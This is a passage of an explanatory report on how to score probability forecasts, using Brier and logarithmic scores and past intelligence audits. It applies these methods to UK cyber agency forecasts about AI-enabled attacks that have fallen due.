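The Brier score for the whole invented set is 0.116 if each forecast is given its most flattering probability, and 0.163 if each is given its least flattering one. Always saying 80% scores 0.160, so on the least flattering reading the agency did no better than the base rate. But that reading takes "highly likely" to mean 80% for the three events that happened and 90% for the one that did not. If the agency meant the same number each time it used a word, its score lies between 0.131 and 0.148, which beats the base rate across the whole range. A scorer should publish the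 midpoint score with both ranges, and should not give a verdict that changes within the narrower one.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score further below it. This score is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who said 99% and was wrong scores −4.6, and one who said 99.9% scores −6.9. The Brier penalties for the same two errors are almost identical, at 0.980 and 0.998. A forecaster who said 100% and was wrong has a logarithmic score of minus infinity. MacKay's mathematics department at York switched its football prediction tournaments to the logarithmic score after 2014, and some players finished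 with minus infinity because they gave an outcome 100% near the end and were wrong.

The heavier penalty matters most for rare disasters, where the Brier score can favour the more dangerous mistake. *The problem with the Brier score* considers an event with a true chance of 10%. A forecaster who says 0% gets a better Brier score on average than one who says 25% (0.100 against 0.1125). Yet a government that hears "no chance" may make no plans, while one that hears 25% will at worst spend too much. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that for any event with a chance below 50%, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast of more than double the true probability. They suggest that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems in which overconfidence could lead to deaths. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical,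 and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* also favours the logarithmic score, because the quadratic and spherical scores do worse at ranking forecasters.

The logarithmic score is harder to use on official warnings. The top range of the yardstick stops just short of 100%, and the phrase "almost certain" doesn't show where in that range the agency's estimate lay. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 3.0 points for an estimate of 95% and 6.9 for 99.9%, and it grows without limit as the estimate approaches 100%. A single wrongly recorded outcome can also outweigh the rest of the record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if scorers get a steady fraction of outcomes wrong, forecasters can improve their logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities even when those are right.

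For forecasts expressed in words, the Brier score is the safer main measure. The logarithmic score is a useful second check on "almost certain" and "remote chance" judgements if the scorer limits the allowed probabilities in advance, as Metaculus does with its range of 0.1% to 99.9%. On the invented set, the agency does better on both scores than it would have by always saying 80%. Its average logarithmic score is −0.41, compared with −0.50 for always saying 80%.

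### Disputed outcomes, failed conditions and early results

Real outcomes often don't fit neatly into 1 or 0. In the Canadian study, Mandel and Barnes had no clear outcome for about 20% of the forecasts with numbers, and left them out of the main analysis. As a check, they included these forecasts, counting a partial non-occurrence as 0.25, an unknown outcome as 0.50 and a partial occurrence as 0.75. This raised the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090.

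Scoring an outcome as 0.50 is reasonable for events that partly happened, but lenient when an event either did or did not happen and nobody knows which. Scored this way, an 85% forecast gets a penalty of 0.1225. Its true penalty is either 0.0225 or 0.7225, which average 0.3725. If a fifth of the outcomes in a set were unknown, the rule would make the overall score look better by 0.05.

A simpler and more open method is to publish two scores, one with all disputed cases resolved in the agency's favour and one with them all resolved against it. If the failed 85% forecast in the invented set were in dispute, the two scores would be 0.067 and 0.137. Whether the agency was rated good or very good would then depend on how that one dispute was resolved, and readers ought to see that.

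A conditional forecast gets no score if its condition fails. Metaculus annuls such forecasts and distinguishes them from "ambiguous" ones, where the question was sound but nobody can establish the facts. Mandel and Barnes excluded all conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgements in their reports.

Issuers can avoid losing these forecasts by giving a probability for each branch. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes how the US intelligence tournament did this. For one question, forecasters gave the probability of another North Korean nuclear test if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and the probability if it did not. Only the forecast whose condition was met counted, but one of the two conditions was always met. The NCSC's 2025 forecast about critical systems covers only the case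 in which defences lag. Because the forecasts dropped for unmet conditions can be the ones an agency was most likely to get wrong, a scorer should report how many were dropped.

Deadlines can bias scores calculated before the forecast period ends. An event forecast "by 2028" can be scored as soon as it happens, but if it doesn't happen, it can't be scored until the period ends. A scorer who counts only the forecasts resolved by the middle of 2027 will therefore find only successes among the "likely" forecasts and only failures among the "unlikely" ones. This favours alarming forecasts over reassuring ones, however good either kind is. If an agency gives ten events a 60% chance, six of them eventually happen, and three of those happen in the first half of the period, its interim Brier score is 0.16 and its final score is 0.24.

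Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in tests of AI forecasters. In one data set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had already resolved. Scorers of published warnings can avoid this flaw by waiting until the due date and then scoring every forecast due that day. Metaculus needs a different rule because it lets people revise their forecasts daily. When a question resolves early, Metaculus gives everyone a neutral score of zero for the remaining days. Otherwise, forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100%, when the question can only resolve "yes", and lowering their forecasts later.

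### Repeated, related and missing forecasts

A forecast that appears in a summary, a chapter and a speech should count once, as in the Canadian study. If the agency changes the probability, the scorer can weight each version by how long it stood. If an agency says 60% for twelve months and 90% for the next six, and the event then happens, its score is (12 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.01) ÷ 18, or 0.11. The tournament also scored each day's forecast. Scoring only the final version would overstate the agency's accuracy, because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. Moore and colleagues report that the average Brier score fell from 0.14 in a question's last week to 0.10 on its last day.

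Scoring related forecasts takes more judgement. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting, in 2024, dozens of American political events for 2025. A forecaster who simply assumes one winner of the presidential election will do very well or very badly on all of them, and the best score in a large field may well go to someone who gambled this way. Official forecasts that share an assumption about AI progress can also fail together. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. A scorer of official warnings could do the same, but must set the weights before knowing the outcomes.

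Forecasts that a scorer leaves out can affect an agency's true score more than the ones that are counted. Suppose the agency in the invented set had made five more forecasts at 85% that were too vague to resolve. If all five events happened, its true score would be 0.099. If none did, it would be 0.332, far worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

Mandel and Barnes also tested this. Roughly 16% of the forecasts had no number, mostly because of words such as "could" and "might". When they set these forecasts to 50%, the average score became 0.097. This test cannot show whether the vague forecasts were badly wrong, because a forecast of 50% scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens.

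The likely direction of the bias is easier to guess for cyber attacks. An attack may leave victims, reports and court cases, but few people report that an attack did not happen. Predicted attacks that never happened will therefore tend to be marked "unknown", and leaving them out raises the proportion of warnings that seem to have come true. A scorer should list every exclusion with its reason, and ideally decide on exclusions from the forecast's wording alone.

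### How many forecasts a verdict needs

Suppose an agency says 85% for events that really happen 70% of the time. That is a serious fault, since its failures are twice as common as it claims. To detect it, a scorer might accept a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a sound agency and want an 80% chance of catching a faulty one. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasts is:

n = [1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)]² ÷ (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 42

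In the formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% and the 80%. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives 48 forecasts. If all 48 are made at 85%, about 41 of the events should happen, and the scorer would doubt the agency if 36 or fewer did. With only ten forecasts, the scorer could not object until four had failed, and would catch the faulty agency about one time in three.

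Even if all 14 forecasts in the NCSC's key judgements were scorable, they would be far too few. Correlation between outcomes makes the shortage worse. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, 48 forecasts would carry about as much information as eight independent ones. A scorer can pool assessments from several years or several agencies, but one agency's caution can then mask another's overconfidence.

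Comparing two forecasters on the same events also requires many questions. MacKay calculates that, over 100 questions with even odds, someone whose probabilities are off by ten points still has a 16% chance of beating a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. If two forecasters typically differ by ten points, the gap in their Brier scores over 100 questions should exceed 0.02 before anyone takes it as a sign of skill. MacKay won the department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck.

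Forecasts of rare events are even harder to compare. In an example from Serafini and colleagues, one model gives each of 10,000 cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and another gives each a third of that. The expected number of cells with an earthquake is ten under the first model and about three under the second, but any count from 2 to 12 is inconclusive about which model is better. Serafini and colleagues recommend publishing a confidence interval for the difference in scores and declaring no winner if it includes zero.

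With only ten forecasts in the invented set, a single outcome can determine whether the agency beats the base rate. If one of the four 97% events had not happened, the agency's Brier score would have been 0.231. The base rate would have dropped to 70%, and always saying 70% would have scored 0.210. The agency would then have done 10% worse than the base rate instead of 14% better.

### Good scores from easy forecasts

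An agency can get a good Brier score by predicting what everyone expects. If it makes 100 forecasts at 97%, and 97 of the events happen, it scores 0.029, much better than the invented agency's 0.137. But always giving the base rate would have earned the same score. The variance is tiny, and the discrimination is zero because the agency gave the three events that didn't happen the same probability as the 97 that did.

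Raw scores from different sets of events are therefore not comparable. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the toss-ups scores 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% base rate but improves the toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15. This second forecaster scores about 0.10 overall and looks better, although the first one's skill may be worth far more to a security agency.

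A forecaster can fake good calibration just as easily, as the teacher did by giving every pupil the same chance of passing, but the Brier score can reveal this. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. A rival gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. The rival's calibration is worse, but their Brier score is about 14% better because the score also rewards discrimination.

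Comparison with the base rate reveals when an agency has made near-certain forecasts only about likely events or only about unlikely ones, but it can fail when the agency mixes the two. Suppose an agency gives 97% to ten things that are bound to continue and 3% to ten absurd ones, and is right every time. The base rate of the set is 50%, so the variance and the discrimination are both 0.25, and the agency appears to have explained all the variance with forecasts its readers could have made themselves.

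Only an event-by-event comparison reveals this. The scorer can use the past frequency of each kind of event as its probability, or ask informed outsiders to assign probabilities to the same sentences when the agency publishes them. MacKay's closest rival in 2010 copied bookmakers' odds, which were almost as good as anything the mathematicians devised. If outsiders without secret intelligence match an agency's score, its forecasts have added little to what the public already knew.

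Publishing how often the agency used each probability also helps. The organisers of the US tournament avoided questions whose answers seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because they considered such questions too easy. That standard would have excluded the NCSC's many "almost certainly" judgements.

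## What audits of past intelligence forecasts found

Judging an agency's calibration takes dozens of scorable forecasts, far more than the NCSC's AI assessments contain. Researchers have scored larger sets of forecasts by intelligence analysts in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands. Nearly all of those forecasts concern politics and security in particular countries, but the results give some idea of how often analysts are right when they call something likely and what mistakes they tend to make.

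### The Canadian forecasts

Unlike most scorers, Mandel and Barnes had numbers that the analysts themselves recorded at the time. The forecasts came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat between March 2005 and December 2011. Barnes directed the analysts' division and had assigned a number to each probability word, as Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options in 2014. "Almost certain", for example, meant 90%.

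The division's reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Mandel and Barnes dropped forecasts without a number or a clear outcome, and a few with several authors or incomplete records. That left 1,514, about two-thirds of the unconditional forecasts. Two experts from outside the division decided which events had happened. They split the forecasts between them, except for 50 that both coded, and agreed on 90% of those.

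The analysts' forecasts were very good. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Always giving the base rate would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

Mandel and Barnes also measured discrimination with the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. To draw the curve, a scorer turns the forecasts into yes-or-no warnings at every possible cut-off, such as "warn if the probability is above 25%". For each cut-off, the scorer plots the share of real events that would have triggered a warning against the share of non-events that would have triggered one. The area under the curve is the chance that the analysts gave a higher probability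 to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The ten invented forecasts from the previous section show how the area is calculated. Eight events happened and two did not, which makes 16 pairs of one event that happened and one that did not. The agency gave the event that happened the higher probability in 11 pairs, the same probability in four and a lower one in one. Each tie counts as half, so the area is (11 + 2) ÷ 16, or 0.81. The Canadian analysts scored 0.940. Senior analysts scored higher than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909), and forecasts that experts rated easier scored higher than harder ones (0.966 against 0.913). Whether a forecast covered a period of more or less than six months made no detectable difference.

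The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it would be the same if the analysts had halved every number. Their calibration was good but not perfect, mainly because they were underconfident. On average, their probabilities were 7.6 percentage points closer to 50% than their record justified. The median gap was 10.6 points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones. It was 7.1 points for forecasts that mattered more to policy and 4.4 for those that mattered less.

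This reverses the usual finding that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts grew more cautious when a mistake would have worse consequences, because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. Participants in academic studies are usually anonymous and have less to fear from a confident error.

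The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes left out might have been worse than the ones they scored. Their own checks, described in the previous section, raised the Brier score only to 0.090 and 0.097. A stricter check gives every forecast with an unclear outcome or no number a score of 0.25, as if the analysts had put the probability at 50%. The overall score then rises to about 0.13, which is still far better than the score from always forecasting the base rate. This conclusion would change only if the omitted forecasts were much worse than 50% guesses.

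### Correcting underconfidence afterwards

Because the analysts' errors ran in a consistent direction, Mandel and Barnes could correct them with a formula:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the analyst's probability, t is the corrected one and a sets the strength of the correction. The formula raises the odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes, and if a is above 1, every probability except 50% moves away from 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that a = 2.2 worked best. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power 2.2 is about 11.2, so the corrected odds are about 11.2 to 1, or a probability of 92%. With the same value of a, 60% becomes 71% and 25% becomes 8%.

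The correction reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. It left discrimination unchanged because it kept the forecasts in the same order. The Brier score would therefore have fallen from 0.074 to about 0.060.

Analysts could not use a figure such as 92% on the division's nine-point scale, so Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding each adjusted forecast to the nearest value on the scale. A 75% forecast became 90%, and a 90% forecast became 100%. The typical gap was then 4.6 points, nearly as small as without rounding. But turning "almost certain" into certainty is risky, because if one such event fails to happen, the logarithmic score is minus infinity, and a minister who heard "certain" may have no plan for that outcome.

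Mandel and Barnes used the same forecasts to choose the value of *a* and to measure the improvement, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the correction. They also warn that regular readers may already have learned to treat a cautious source's "likely" as "very likely". If the agency then corrects its forecasts without telling these readers, they will correct the forecasts a second time.

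### Whether the questions were easy

A low Brier score can result from easy questions, and Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the Canadian results were comparable with Tetlock's. His experts had done worst on forecasts that often looked five years ahead or more. In the Canadian set, 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. Tetlock and Mellers led the team that won the US intelligence forecasting tournament, and its best groups had Brier scores similar to the Canadians' over similar periods.

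More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires giving 100% or 90% to an event that happens, or 0% or 10% to one that does not. The remaining forecasts must have averaged at least 0.138. That average overstates how badly the analysts did on difficult questions, because it includes every miss, but it shows how much the near-certain forecasts contributed to the overall score.

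The experts' ratings of difficulty don't settle how hard the questions were. They classed 55% of the questions as harder, which led Tetlock and Mellers to ask, "Harder than what?" The experts also gave their ratings afterwards, when an outcome can seem to have been obvious all along. A forecast may also prove correct when events nearly went the other way. If nobody dies in a clash between Chinese and Japanese ships by the due date, a forecaster who gave such deaths a low probability scores well, even though one nervous officer could have changed the result.

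In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes used a larger set of forecasts to test the objection that easy questions explained the results. They examined 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them by translating probability words into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. Forecasts in the key judgements were as accurate as the rest, although they presumably address weightier matters and should have been less accurate if the objection were right. Forecasts of 5% or less, or 95% or more, which one would expect to be the easiest, showed worse discrimination than the rest.

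This reply only partly answers the objection. An analyst's certainty is an indirect sign that a question is easy, since an analyst may cautiously say 75% on a question that any newspaper reader would find easy. A direct test would have been to ask informed outsiders the same questions at the time.

The larger study also found that 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, used language too imprecise to code. Even with all of these set to 50%, the analysts did much better than several guessing strategies, but their readers still had to interpret the imprecise language. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this Canadian research and found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts had attached numbers. Accuracy fell substantially, however, if readers relied on their own interpretations of the probability words. An agency's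 forecasts can therefore be very accurate by its own scoring but less accurate as its customers understand them.

### Inferring probabilities from vague text

For most published forecasts, a scorer cannot obtain any internal numbers. Lehner and colleagues asked at least three readers to estimate the probability that the text of their 14 documents implied for each event, regardless of the readers' own beliefs. The researchers averaged these estimates and compared them with the independent raters' findings. The readers' estimates were fairly consistent, though one reader's averaged 71% and another's 62%.

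The raters could determine whether 187 of the 237 events had happened, though in some cases only one of the two could tell. On average, the implied probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points. For example, of 51 events with an implied probability of about 90%, 41 happened. That is reasonable calibration for documents that use phrases such as "fair chance".

Discrimination looked much worse, with an average implied probability of 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that did not. Lehner and colleagues attribute this largely to what authors choose to publish. Authors leave out the obvious and prefer to describe what is likely to happen, so 61% of the probabilities fell between 70% and 90%. A forecaster who publishes only the forecasts close to 75% will show almost no discrimination, even if the unpublished ones separated events from non-events well.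 The same problem would affect a score for the NCSC's key judgements, where seven of the 12 yardstick words are "almost certainly".

For 11 of the documents, readers inferred the probabilities years later, when they might have known the outcomes, and this hindsight could have made the forecasts look better than they were. To test this, the researchers had readers assess three documents from the private publisher Stratfor when the forecast period began. The forecasts in these documents scored slightly better than those in four comparable older ones. The researchers therefore found no sign that hindsight had improved the results, but seven documents are too few to rule it out.

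The forecasts were less overconfident than the team had expected. Events happened somewhat less often than the text implied at six of the seven probability levels with enough data, but at the 80% level, 28 of 34 events happened. By contrast, *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), the team's earlier analysis of ten of the documents, cites a study of doctors who were 80% sure of a pneumonia diagnosis and were right about 18% of the time.

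### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. US intelligence agencies ran one internally, using points instead of money. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 questions from 41 classified reports and posted them on this market. Five experienced analysts also read the reports and inferred probabilities from them, although most questions had only two or three readers.

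The market was more accurate, with an average error of 30 percentage points, compared with 42 for the probabilities inferred from the reports. The market might have benefited from newer information, because the researchers posted the questions 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But its advantage was smallest for the questions with the longest delays, and when the readers allowed for recent events, their average error fell only to 39 points.

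In *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, Mandel argued that the readers might have caused the difference. They had stated their own forecasts just before inferring the reports' forecasts, and the two sets correlated at 0.52. Mandel also calculated Brier scores for the readers' own forecasts.

| Source of the probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
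| Readers' inference from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers, working alone, were about as accurate as the market. They were less accurate only when they had to work out what a report implied, which suggests that the inference introduced errors.

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered that the correlation between readers' own forecasts and their inferences from the reports proves little. Anyone who forecasts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's forecasts will produce two similar lists, because both will show warm summers and cold winters. A fairer comparison is between one reader's own forecasts and another reader's inferences, which had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.43 when both came from the same reader. From the difference, they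 estimated that readers' own opinions explained about 12% of the variance in their inferences. They also said they had set out to score the reports as readers understood them, regardless of what the authors had meant.

The study therefore shows that the reports' wording conveyed probabilities poorly, not that the analysts who wrote them were worse forecasters than the market. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' inferences differed by 50 percentage points or more. The reports may still have been useful. In 37 cases, readers changed their own forecast in the opposite direction from the report's, and in 32 of these they became more accurate, presumably because the report's account of the causes was better than its forecast.

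Only 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who gave every event an 18% chance would have scored about 0.15, better than either the reports or the market, although nobody knew that figure in advance. When the reports implied a chance of around 70%, 8 of 24 events happened, compared with 4 of 15 when the market gave a similar chance.

The researchers' wording of the questions may explain part of this. In an invented example that they offer as typical, a report's warning of "widespread fighting" between two groups becomes a question about at least 100 deaths within a week. The second event is narrower and so less likely, and a reader who applies the report's probability to it will overestimate its likelihood. A scorer who adds a threshold to an NCSC warning could make the same mistake. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the reports did no better on the 28 questions that kept their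 vague wording. Another possible explanation is that reports about danger tend to discuss things that could go wrong, most of which do not.

### Trainee analysts in the Netherlands

In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) scored 105 assessments that analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote during a training course between 2018 and 2023. The trainees used open sources to answer questions about real security issues. The researchers converted each probability word to the midpoint of its range on the Dutch military scale.

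The average Brier score was 0.185. About 30% of the events happened, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored roughly 0.21, only slightly worse. The trainees were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 50%, and they were much better at predicting that something would not happen than that it would. Around a quarter of their forecasts were 50–50, which the Canadian analysts rarely used, and only 28% of those events happened. Many trainees who wrote "even chance" may have meant that they did not know.

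Manger and van der Weide also rated how well each assessment followed the US standards in ICD 203. Assessments with higher ratings tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation was only 0.36 in absolute value. Rigor seems to help, but rating it is a poor substitute for checking outcomes, since some of the least rigorous assessments were right and some rigorous ones were wrong.

### What carries over to AI threats

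The audits found different errors in different settings, so a scorer cannot assume that an unaudited agency is underconfident or that it is overconfident. The table lists each Brier score next to the score for always forecasting the base rate.

| Forecasts | Source of the probabilities | Number scored | Brier score | Base-rate score | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian unit, 2005–2011 | Analysts' own numbers | 1,514 | 0.074 | 0.240 | Underconfidence |
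| US estimates, Stratfor and Jane's | Readers' inference | 187 | about 0.19 | about 0.24 | High probabilities somewhat too high |
| US reports, 2012–2014 | Readers' inference | 99 | 0.252 | about 0.15 | Events much rarer than implied |
| Dutch trainees, 2018–2023 | Midpoints of official ranges | 105 | 0.185 | about 0.21 | Overconfidence above 50% |

Like the NCSC, the Canadian unit employs professional analysts who use a fixed scale and answer to officials. If accountability made the Canadians cautious, it may do the same in Britain. But the accuracy of the Canadian forecasts is a poor guide to the accuracy of AI warnings, partly because almost all of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while the NCSC's AI assessments look about two years ahead. The longer Canadian forecasts were no less accurate than the shorter ones, but that comparison cannot show what happens in a second year.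 Two years falls between the Canadian range and the five years or more at which Tetlock's experts did badly.

The subject also affects how hard a forecast is to get right. Both of the Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes quote predict no change, one that two countries will not start a war and the other that a country and an armed group will not become closer allies. They don't report how many of the 1,514 were like this. In regional politics, predicting no change over six months is often a safe forecast, and analysts have decades of earlier crises to learn from. Most of the NCSC's AI forecasts predict change, in a technology with a short history. In 2026 alone, AI models went from failing AISI's easier network test to breaking into its well-defended one. An analyst who assumed continuity would have missed that change, but some of the dramatic predictions in the US reports did not come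 true.

The Canadian forecasts also covered many separate events, whereas many forecasts about AI can be wrong at the same time. Even an agency with an excellent record on regional politics could therefore get many of its AI forecasts wrong in a single year.

The findings about wording probably apply better to forecasts of AI-enabled threats, because they depend less on the subject. The Canadian researchers found many forecasts too vague to score, and readers of the classified US reports often disagreed about what probabilities the forecasts implied.

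The Canadian correction should not be applied to the NCSC's forecasts. It would raise "highly likely" from its midpoint of 85% to 98%. If the NCSC were as underconfident as the correction implies and 95% of such events happened, the expected Brier score would improve from 0.058 to 0.048. If the NCSC resembled the Dutch trainees and only 70% happened, the expected score would worsen from 0.233 to 0.288.

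## Checking AI threat forecasts that have fallen due

Nobody has audited AI threat forecasts as Mandel and Barnes audited Canadian intelligence forecasts. But a few have passed their due dates, and events so far could be enough to settle some of the others. The checks below give each forecast one of three verdicts: the event happened, it did not happen, or there is too little public evidence to tell. These verdicts do not rate the forecaster. Under a strict reading, an event counts as having happened only if there is evidence for every part of the forecast sentence, including AI's role. Under a lenient reading, the evidence only has to fit some ordinary meaning of the words.

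### More attacks and more impact by January 2026

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. The agency's own incident counts are the obvious place to check this forecast. The figures below come from the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*, which reports the 2025 review, and Constantin's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026).

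| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Only the year to August 2025 falls entirely within the forecast period. Compared with the year before, reports fell by 12%, incidents needing support fell by one, and nationally significant incidents rose by 129%. Depending on the count chosen, a scorer could therefore conclude that attacks had fallen, stayed level or more than doubled. Reports and nationally significant incidents moved in opposite directions again the following year, when reports rose by 6% and nationally significant incidents fell by 61%.

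The year to August 2023 is a better baseline than the year to August 2024, more than half of which came after the NCSC published its forecast. The agency provided support in 371 incidents in the year to August 2023, and that number had risen by 16% by the year to August 2025.

The number of nationally significant incidents depends on staff judgement as well as on what attackers do. According to Insurance Times, the label covers attacks with a serious impact on a large organisation or on government, and those that pose a considerable risk to central government or essential services. Staff decide what counts as "serious" or "considerable". They gave the label to 21% of supported incidents in the 2024 review, 48% in the 2025 review and 24% in the 2026 review. Attacks may have become worse and then milder, but the agency may also have applied the label differently or taken on a different mix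 of cases. A scorer would need the ratings for individual incidents to distinguish between these explanations.

RUSI reported that the NCSC counted over 200 infrastructure incidents in the year to May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If that count uses the same units as the annual review, most of those incidents were not nationally significant, because only 80 incidents of any kind were in the year to August. If it uses different units, the two counts should not be added or compared.

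A separate official series is less alarming. UK organisations must report certain data breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO's *SMEs must do more to combat the growing threat of cyber attacks* counts over 3,000 cyber breaches in 2023. When Martin (2026) analysed the data this November in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*, 2023 was still the record year. Neither 2024 nor 2025 can have exceeded it, so this series shows no rise in incidents during the forecast period.

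Reports of ransomware to the ICO fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 752 in 2024 and 620 in 2025. The Record's *UK hit by more ransomware and cyberattacks last year than ever before* shows that they had risen every year from 2019 to 2023, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI and extended the trend would have predicted another rise.

Classification may explain some of the fall. The NCSC noted in 2024 that some gangs had stopped encrypting their victims' files and only threatened to publish stolen data. Martin could not establish whether the ICO counts such cases as ransomware, and the ICO puts most of the latest incidents in a catch-all category, "other cyber incidents". Reclassification cannot explain why the total stayed below its 2023 level, but under-reporting might, since the ICO only hears about incidents that organisations discover and report.

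| Series | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the NCSC | Year to August 2024 to year to August 2025 | −12% |
| Incidents needing NCSC support | Year to August 2023 to year to August 2025 | +16% |
| Nationally significant incidents | Year to August 2024 to year to August 2025 | +129% |
| All cyber incidents reported to the ICO | 2023 to 2024 and 2025 | No rise |
| Ransomware reported to the ICO | 2023 to 2025 | −51% |

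The case for greater impact is stronger. In its 2024 review, the NCSC put 12 incidents at the top end of its scale, three times as many as a year earlier. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover also came within the forecast period. Constantin reports that the NCSC said the attack helped hold UK economic growth to 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. But none of these figures shows that AI made the attacks worse.

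At least one official count of serious attacks more than doubled, so the event happened on a lenient reading. A strict reading requires a rise in both volume and impact, with AI as a cause, and the public record does not establish that. We therefore cannot decide whether the forecast came true.

### The surge of autumn 2026

There is now, in December 2026, much better evidence of a surge, so anyone looking back will be tempted to be more generous. The ICO recorded 1,371 cyber incidents from July to September, more than in any earlier quarter. Satter (2026) surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms for the Reuters article *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise at 30% to 100%. The head of Sygnia, an Israeli firm, said it turned away as many victims in a single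 day as in the first six months of the year.

The percentages in the survey do not all measure the same thing, because some firms compared October with the same month in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026. The number of clients a firm turns away depends on its staffing as well as on attacks, and some British firms told Martin that they were busy but not overwhelmed. Press accounts have also simplified the result. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports in its opening sentence that breaches doubled, which was the top of the reported range. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reprints the Reuters story, so it is not a second piece of evidence.

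The surge came about nine months too late to count toward the 2024 forecast, even if it is as large as it looks and AI caused all of it. It should count toward the May 2025 assessment, in which the NCSC called AI "highly likely" to increase the volume and impact of intrusions to 2027. Counting it toward both would credit the agency twice for one event. A warning that comes true late may still have been useful to a company that started preparing early, but the scorer should record it as late.

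### Advanced uses before 2025

A scorer has to decide what counts as an advanced use before resolving the NCSC's judgement that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". The assessment mentions advanced malware generation and malware that could evade security filters. A reasonable test is therefore whether an attacker used AI before the end of 2024 to do something technically difficult against a real network, such as finding and exploiting an unknown weakness.

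Two events from 2024 come close. In January, criminals used AI-generated likenesses of senior staff in a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million. The deception was elaborate, but it was social engineering, which the NCSC treated as AI's most accessible use. In November, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable, previously unknown weakness in SQLite, a widely used database program. The discovery was technically advanced, but defenders were using the agent, and the developers fixed the weakness before it reached an official release.

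In its December 2024 review, the NCSC wrote that highly capable states "will most likely be able to" use AI to create more advanced attacks, so it evidently thought such attacks were still to come. This is weak evidence because the agency was in effect judging its own forecast, though it had access to intelligence that outsiders lack.

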